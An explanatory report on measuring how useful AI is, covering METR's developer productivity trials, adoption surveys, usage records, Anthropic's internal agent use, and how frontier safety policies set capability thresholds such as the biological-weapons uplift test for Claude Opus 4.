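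This reasoning assumes that researchers can recognise a good proposal. If an evaluation looks sensible but measures the wrong thing, they may spend weeks building it before they find out. With 40 hours of design work, one hour of reading and no other costs, a model has to succeed 2.5% of the time. If researchers also mistake one bad proposal in ten for a good one and waste 80 hours each time, the required success rate rises to about 11%. Such mistakes are likely to be common because judgment tasks are hard to check.

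Progress on tasks that are hard to check is also slow to measure, because experts have to read every proposed evaluation. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Models could therefore become useful for choosing research directions some time before anyone has enough scored examples to show it.

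## Do controlled trials show that people get more done with AI?

A success rate on delegated work measures how often an agent finishes the job, but not how long the person would have taken without it. In a *randomised uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results with and without it.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers who were already using coding agents produced more work than those who weren't. The agents may have helped, but productive people may also be quicker to try new tools. When a coin flip decides who uses AI, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, which matters less as the groups get bigger.

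A trial that measures time can report the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If tasks take 80 minutes with AI allowed and 100 minutes without, S is −20%. S includes the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking answers and redoing failures, which benchmarks leave out. If time is all that matters, AI crosses the usefulness threshold for a kind of work when S falls below zero. No existing measure comes closer to the definition, but S is an average, so AI may already be worth using for some people and tasks when S is above zero. The same method can measure how much AI helps with misuse, and Luca Righetti of METR helped run such a trial in biology.

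### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

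Each developer listed real problems to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

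The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

Most earlier experiments had found that AI sped developers up. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at building a basic web server, though Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most programming work and probably resembles a lot of what the models saw in training. Another experiment found a 21% speed-up. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

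Counting output has a different problem, because developers can split the same work into more pieces or write more code to do the same thing. Kwa (2026) estimates that developers in METR's trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, so measuring the trial in lines of code would have shown a gain. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip. The same problem affects attempts to use the amount of code AI companies produce to infer how much AI speeds up their research.

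Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Under the delegation rule from earlier, AI needs a higher success rate to be worth using for people who can fix a problem quickly by hand, which helps explain why it slowed these developers down. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits this explanation, though the trial was too small to establish it.

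In a blog post about the trial, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that the developers were still learning to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. A quarter of the developers got faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that some earlier trials had found a speed-up among people with similar or less experience. He also pointed out that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look better in a trial even if they worked no faster than before they started using it. The recordings showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. That is reasonable evidence against a short learning curve, but it doesn't show whether people get faster after hundreds of hours with the tools.

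Becker and colleagues said that developers might well be faster with AI on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result even for experts working on their own code. The models they tested are now far behind the best ones, so the 19% slowdown is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought the cut had been 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they took 80 minutes with it when they actually took 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

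The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to judge because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without it. Some also said that using AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

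This error also affects when people choose to use AI. Developers in the trial could always work without AI, so being allowed to use it could not have slowed them down on average if they had wanted only to save time and had known when it would help. Yet the recordings show that they used it on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. The delegation rule assumes that people know a model's success rate and how much effort it takes to check its work. People who overestimate the success rate or underestimate the effort will start using AI before it reaches the usefulness threshold, and may never notice.

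### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. The trial had 57 developers, 143 repositories (stores of a project's code) and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
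|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and the intervals for the two trials overlap slightly, so the apparent reversal in the returning developers' result is uncertain.

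METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost many of those who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

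Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. The developer withholds three of those four from the trial.

| Tasks | Time by hand | Time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 600 minutes | 420 minutes | 30% |
| The seven in the trial | 420 minutes | 375 minutes | 11% |

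The trial measures those seven tasks correctly but misses almost two-thirds of the benefit. Suppose four out of five developers are like this one, while the fifth saves 60% with AI and refuses to join the trial. The true average saving is 36%, but the trial still measures 11%. A larger trial would not help, because it would miss the same people and tasks.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short.

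Agents made it harder to record how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the agent saved 40 minutes, but a developer who records the full hour from start to finish will report no saving. The problem gets worse when someone runs several agents at once.

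METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Most of the problems do make the estimates too low, but how much too low depends on whether the people who refused were right about AI. In the first trial, developers' expectations were wrong by more than 40 percentage points. If the most enthusiastic developers were just the most mistaken, losing them would introduce little bias. But even if they overestimated the benefit on every task, they may have been right about which tasks AI helps with most, and a gap between 2 hours and 20 is unlikely to be entirely imagined.

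METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggests "material acceleration". The estimates alone can't support a claim that strong, but METR also relies on interviews and on developers' refusals to do paid work without AI. Those refusals are good evidence that developers valued AI by then, though they may have valued the reduced effort as well as the time saved.

The alternatives METR is considering all have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but would bring back the artificial tasks of earlier experiments. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce withholding. But more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers because they differ so much from one another. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules,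 but they will get more expensive as AI improves, since METR would have to pay people for the extra time they take without it.

### Time saved and value added

Saving time on a task is only useful if the task was worth doing. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which METR (2026) published in May, separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work someone would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work they choose to do once they have it. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the value of their work.

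In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then doubles the speed of writing code changes. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

The old workload of four documents and four changes would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. For value, METR uses the square root of documents times changes, which means that each extra change is worth less if the number of documents stays the same. Value rises from √(4 × 4), or 4, to √(4 × 8), or about 5.7, an uplift of 41%. The three measures move much further apart if AI makes the code changes five times as fast:

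| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Value falls between the other two measures only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they know. Still, the example shows why a large time saving can come with a modest gain. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". One example is making an attractive project chart that nobody had needed before.

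In work published in February, METR (2026), Amy Deng tried to estimate time savings without a trial. She used 5,305 transcripts from January of seven METR staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, and Deng divided that by the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times.

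Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. The transcripts leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours with an agent that makes them four times as fast and four hours in meetings, their eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without the agent, so they are 2.5 times as fast overall. The model also tended to give longer estimates than people did, and Deng could check it against only 34 human estimates. And many of the tasks were optional. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, work they would not have done without AI made up 47% of the estimated time.

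The person with the highest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed gains from running several agents at once. A sample of seven people is too small to show whether running more agents caused the saving, and the extra tasks done in parallel may have been the least valuable ones.

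Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. People therefore seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about both. Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR was measuring a slowdown among the developers it studied at that time. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right.

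METR has other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

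### Does the extra work get finished?

Researchers can count what people finish instead of asking them how productive they feel. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of developer productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a single answer for every situation. The result can depend on the measure, particularly when AI speeds up one stage of a job but not the next.

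*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed software work at 718 companies up to March 2026. It compared changes at companies that had adopted AI with changes at those that adopted it later or not at all, so it was not a randomised trial. After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The rise in finished tasks was small and not statistically significant, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

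Code review seems to have held the companies back. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If an agent saves a developer an hour but adds 40 minutes to a colleague's reviewing, the company gains only 20 minutes. Companies that adopt agents early may differ from the others in ways that affect these results, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would give. But a trial of individual developers could easily miss the extra time their colleagues spend on review.

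Anthropic's trial in the social sciences found a similar pattern. From March 2026, 400 randomly chosen researchers could use Claude Code free for two months. Surveys over the following six months found that they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for checking that their results held up (39% against 28%).

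Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. They may also be Cadillac tasks that researchers started because starting had become easy. The differences in AI use are fairly small, and agents were spreading anyway, with regular use among the social scientists in the survey doubling from 20% to 40% between March and October. Some of the control group had presumably started using them too, which would have hidden part of any effect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude Code, but that interest is unlikely to explain the lack of an increase in papers.

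### When the aim is to learn

When people do a task to learn from it, finishing sooner may not be a gain. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers. They had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the tools afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. AI did not lower the scores of developers who used it to get explanations rather than to do the work for them.

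Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found gains in learning, though of very different sizes. Both express the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' results vary.

| Trial | Effect of the programme | Where it would move an average student |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, secondary schools | +0.26 | From the 50th to the 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | From the 50th to the 53rd |

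Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which mathematics teachers were asked to build Google's Gemini tutor into half of their lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, and 69% of the students engaged with the tutor. The size of the gain is uncertain because students who share a teacher provide less evidence than the same number of independent students. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 0.03 to 0.49.

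The Tennessee trial reported in *One Click Away* lasted two years and covered 18 schools. Students in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy's online lessons along with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches them instead of giving answers. Their gains were about the same as students get from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor seems to have added little. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that students mostly ignored the tutor, asked it about other things or tried to get the answers from it. Philip Oreopoulos, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

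How people used the tutors probably explains some of the difference between the two results. Teachers in Sierra Leone made the tutor part of the lesson, while students in Tennessee could ignore it. But the trials also differed in country, software and length, and the Tennessee students were in remedial sessions, so nobody can attribute the whole difference to use. A better test would give every classroom the same tutor and randomly assign teachers either to lead its use or to leave it to the students.

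## What does adoption reveal about usefulness?

Adoption records can cover millions of people, while a trial covers only those who agree to take part. Economists treat the choice to adopt a product as *revealed preference*, evidence of what people value that doesn't depend on asking them. If someone pays $20 a month for an AI model and keeps renewing, they presumably find it worth the cost. If they value their time at a dollar a minute, they must think it saves them at least 20 minutes a month. The payment sets only a minimum, because someone who saved 20 hours would pay the same $20.

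Adoption is good evidence of usefulness when the person who chooses the tool also pays for it, checks its output, suffers from its mistakes, is free to stop using it, and judges its benefit correctly. At work these conditions often fail. The employer buys the licence, a manager decides who should use it, and a client may find the errors. People can also misjudge the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they kept using AI while it slowed them down. The developers who later refused to do paid work without AI gave stronger evidence than subscribers do, because refusing cost them money.

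### Why adoption rates range from 10% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys for the Federal Reserve. The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives. The table adds the latest Census figure from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the Census survey.

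| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | About 20,000 businesses | Using AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% of firms |
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | Businesses | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Using generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
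| Same survey | Same people | Using it at work at least once in the past week | 35% of workers |
| Same survey | Same people | Using it at work daily in the past week | 12% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 executives | The firm generates text with language models | Firms employing 54% of workers |
| Same survey | Same executives | The firm uses any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | Firms employing 78% of workers |

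The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and the measured rate of AI use rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%, which could be mistaken for a boom in adoption. The rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a move from about 5% to 12%. For professional services such as law and accounting, it rose from about 23% to 33%. Professional firms were therefore nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Factories that use AI to write adverts but not to run machines would explain the difference.

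Weighting firms by their number of employees also raises the adoption rate, because large firms use AI more. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a longer version of the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% with this weighting.

Weighting by employment raises the 18% figure to 32%, closing only 14 of the 60 points between it and the 78% figure. This suggests that differences in who the surveys sample and what they count explain less of the gap than Allen thinks. The question each survey asks probably matters more. An executive can more easily find something to tick on a list of seven technologies, including machine learning for data processing, than a business owner can think of an example from the past two weeks. Allen also suggests that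 executives now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas security worries may once have made firms reluctant to admit to it.

Trends within one wording are more reliable than comparisons between wordings. Kent Applied's adoption figures for all US businesses rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then had to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The earlier trend would have given about 25.2%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

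Willison also revisited a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms retreating from AI, as their rate of AI use fell from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. A dip over a few weeks is poor evidence that firms have found AI useless.

A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives use it regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past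 three years.

Those answers are compatible with AI being very useful for the tasks people give it. Suppose AI doubles an executive's speed during those 1.5 hours. A 40-hour week then produces what used to take 41.5 hours, a gain of less than 4%, too small to notice in a firm's accounts. Employment is an even weaker test of usefulness, because a firm can find a tool well worth its price and keep the same staff. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment.

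### What usage records and spending add

AI companies can see what people do with their models, so they don't have to rely on users to remember and report it honestly. The June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations in the Claude chat app and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth.

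Around 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Business surveys miss all of that use, and little of it would show up in productivity statistics. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. AI may have crossed a usefulness threshold for someone who uses it once a year to do their taxes, but a survey of daily use would count that person as a non-user.

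Usage records can also show how much of a task people hand over. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code took a single prompt. The Claude Code users delegated more, but the records can't show whether they trusted the result because it was good or didn't check it.

The amount of computing people use is an unreliable measure of value. Anthropic finds that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations generally use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, for example, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But a subscriber typically pays the same monthly price whether answers are long or short, so token use doesn't directly measure willingness to pay. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Pharmacists earn nearly three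 times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens, and a short answer about a drug interaction could be worth more than a long report.

These records leave out people who gave up on Claude. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and 86% said that AI made them faster. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, so it also missed people who quit early. If 100 people try a model, 20 keep using it, and 86% of those 20 are faster, the model has helped about 17 of the original 100.

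Company spending fits the idea of revealed preference better, because someone decided the tool was worth paying for. Renewals are more informative than first purchases, which may fund a pilot project that fails. But total spending can fall while usefulness rises. Roodman and Bye estimated that the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold in a year. If people bought ten times as much after such a fall, spending would drop by 23%. Spending can also reflect one trade more than the whole economy. Allen suggests that a few uses, such as software engineering, could account for enough tokens to justify the current investment in AI.

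### Useful but not yet adopted

A person can switch to AI for one task in an afternoon, but a hospital may first need a regulator's approval, a connection to its patient records and staff who trust the results. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around it. The interviews can't show what holds back non-customers, but they suggest why even willing companies take time to adopt AI.

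The work of setting up AI creates a second, higher threshold. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours to connect a model to its systems, after which the model saves ten hours a month. The model is already better than doing the task by hand, but the firm has to use it for ten months to recover the set-up time. If the firm expects a new model to make the set-up obsolete after six months, it would save only 60 hours and should wait. Fast progress can therefore delay adoption, even though it makes AI more useful.

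Firms' plans are a reasonable leading indicator of AI adoption. According to TechInformed, a technology news site reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, businesses in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts have since become more accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and about 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. However, firms make these plans after forming an opinion about whether AI is useful.

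### Adopted but not yet useful

Free access can raise adoption even when a model isn't very useful. People try free models out of curiosity, and a survey of use over the past two weeks counts even one idle question. Employers can inflate adoption more by ordering staff to use AI or by including AI use in performance reviews.

Suppose a company with 100 employees requires everyone to use AI each week. Thirty find it useful, and the other 70 ask it a trivial question every Friday. The company will record 100% weekly adoption. If managers count tokens instead, an employee can raise their count by telling an agent to summarise documents nobody will read, and the least useful work may produce the highest score. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people have a reason to raise it.

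Surveys and usage logs would not reveal the problem, because the 70 employees did use AI. The company could test whether they find it useful by dropping the target and seeing who continues, or by giving each team a budget to spend on AI or something else. It could also check how much of the output anyone used. Without such checks, a high adoption rate in a company with usage targets mainly shows the effect of the targets.

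### How sharp decisions produce a smooth curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve from earlier, with time in place of ability, so the odds (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor each year. If 5% of people use a tool at the start and the odds triple every year, adoption looks like this:

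| Year | Share using the tool | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 14% | 9 points |
| 2 | 32% | 18 points |
| 3 | 59% | 27 points |
| 4 | 81% | 22 points |
| 5 | 93% | 12 points |

If people's thresholds follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example, and the tool improves steadily, total adoption will follow an S-shaped curve even though each person switches abruptly.

Word of mouth can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose the tool is good enough for everyone from the start, but people take it up only after seeing someone else use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. In this case, adoption lags usefulness by years. If thresholds explain the curve instead, the tool becomes useful to people at different times, and each person adopts it soon after it does. Both explanations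 fit the curve, but a jump in use soon after a better model came out would favour thresholds.

The Census figures fit the early part of such a curve. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, which means the odds that a firm used AI grew about 1.7-fold a year. Under the new question, the odds have grown about 1.6-fold in a year. If that continued, half of US firms would use AI by early 2029. But the same figures fit a curve that levels off at 40%. Even in November 2027, the two curves would differ by only about three percentage points, so the data so far are very weak evidence of where adoption will stop.

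### Do organisations set the pace?

The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. But an ability affects people only after companies, professions and regulators have changed how they work, and those changes happen at their own pace.

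Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take six. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 6.4, and even instant discovery would leave six. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for example by doing some of it on computers, rather than concluding that progress in AI is unimportant.

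*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Adoption surveys are broadly consistent with this view, since most US firms still report no use of AI in the past two weeks. But the surveys don't establish it, because some of those firms may not yet have a task for which AI is worth using.

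One reply is that the greatest risks may not depend on how quickly the public adopts AI. The companies that build the models can use them before release, without having to satisfy a regulator or persuade sceptical customers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that staff used interactively were working six times as many hours as the staff. That month, about 23% of US businesses had used AI at all in the previous two weeks. The Census survey behind that figure would count Anthropic the same as a firm that had used a chatbot once.

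An hour of an agent's time isn't worth an hour of a person's, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that Anthropic's output grew sevenfold. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Wilmers and colleagues do report more code per person, more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. Sales could have grown because more companies wanted Claude, but the study also found that the same employees produced more as they took up new tools. Anthropic sells these tools, and its staff are probably more enthusiastic about them than most workers.

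The study also partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in agents' sessions. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. So people limited the pace even at Anthropic, which had reorganised its work around AI. But Anthropic made those changes within months, which suggests that organisational limits may slow an AI company much less than a hospital.

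Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, and plan to test for it directly instead of inferring it from adoption. Public surveys can reasonably track how widely AI's benefits are spreading, but judging this risk requires companies' internal records, which the public sees only when a company releases them. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻 about Anthropic's internal employment report, says that the total hours worked by Anthropic's agents first passed those of its employees in March 2026. Anthropic published the report seven months later, in October, and at METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the leading models would have nearly quadrupled over those months.

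## How do safety policies use capability thresholds?

AI models improve gradually, but the companies that train them have to make yes-or-no decisions about safety, such as whether to release a model or whether to screen every conversation for signs of weapons work. Safety policies tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability.

Suppose screening costs $10 million a year and would prevent 90% of the harm people could do with a model. It becomes worth the money when the expected harm without it passes about $11 million a year. As with the earlier delegation rule, the best decision can change abruptly while the expected harm rises smoothly. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm a future model might do, so companies describe an ability and judge that the harm would become unacceptable around the point where a model gains it. They rarely explain how much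 harm they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining the risk they tolerate.

Companies also have a reason to set thresholds early. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent a lot on it and competitors may be about to release their own, so managers will want to conclude that the model is safe. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy).

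### Three companies' thresholds

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover similar dangers but set their capability thresholds differently. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

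| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds; separately, replacing scarce experts | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | "Critical": finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Help with major attacks that adds severe expected harm |
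| AI research | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | "High": like giving each researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Automating any AI research team at comparable cost, or substantially speeding up progress |

Most of these thresholds describe how useful a model is to someone, such as a novice, a well-funded team or the company's own researchers. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do on its own. Companies use test scores as evidence that a model is above or below a threshold, but none of the thresholds in the table is itself a test score. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

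A threshold based on how much a model helps people also needs a baseline for what they could do otherwise. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on replacing scarce experts, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because small improvements compound. If each of five successive models makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, the fifth makes success 7.6 times as likely as at the start. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never see more than a 1.5-fold increase.

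The companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The Korean forum post *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026) explains that OpenAI requires safeguards for a model rated Critical during development as well as before release. Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2023. Its policy separates what it plans to do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following by itself. It promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case for their safety, but only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

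Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a serious argument because a pause by one company doesn't stop people from using another company's model. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, standards could fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

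### From a definition to a decision

Nobody can test directly whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, so companies use a safer substitute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes an uplift test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the important steps, with and without a model.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against a capability threshold before releasing it in May 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds acquire biological weapons. As a proxy, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had calculated that scores up to 2.8 times as high would keep the risk acceptable, while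 scores five times as high could add a lot of expected harm.

The result was below both cut-offs, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous questions and better protection against model theft. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

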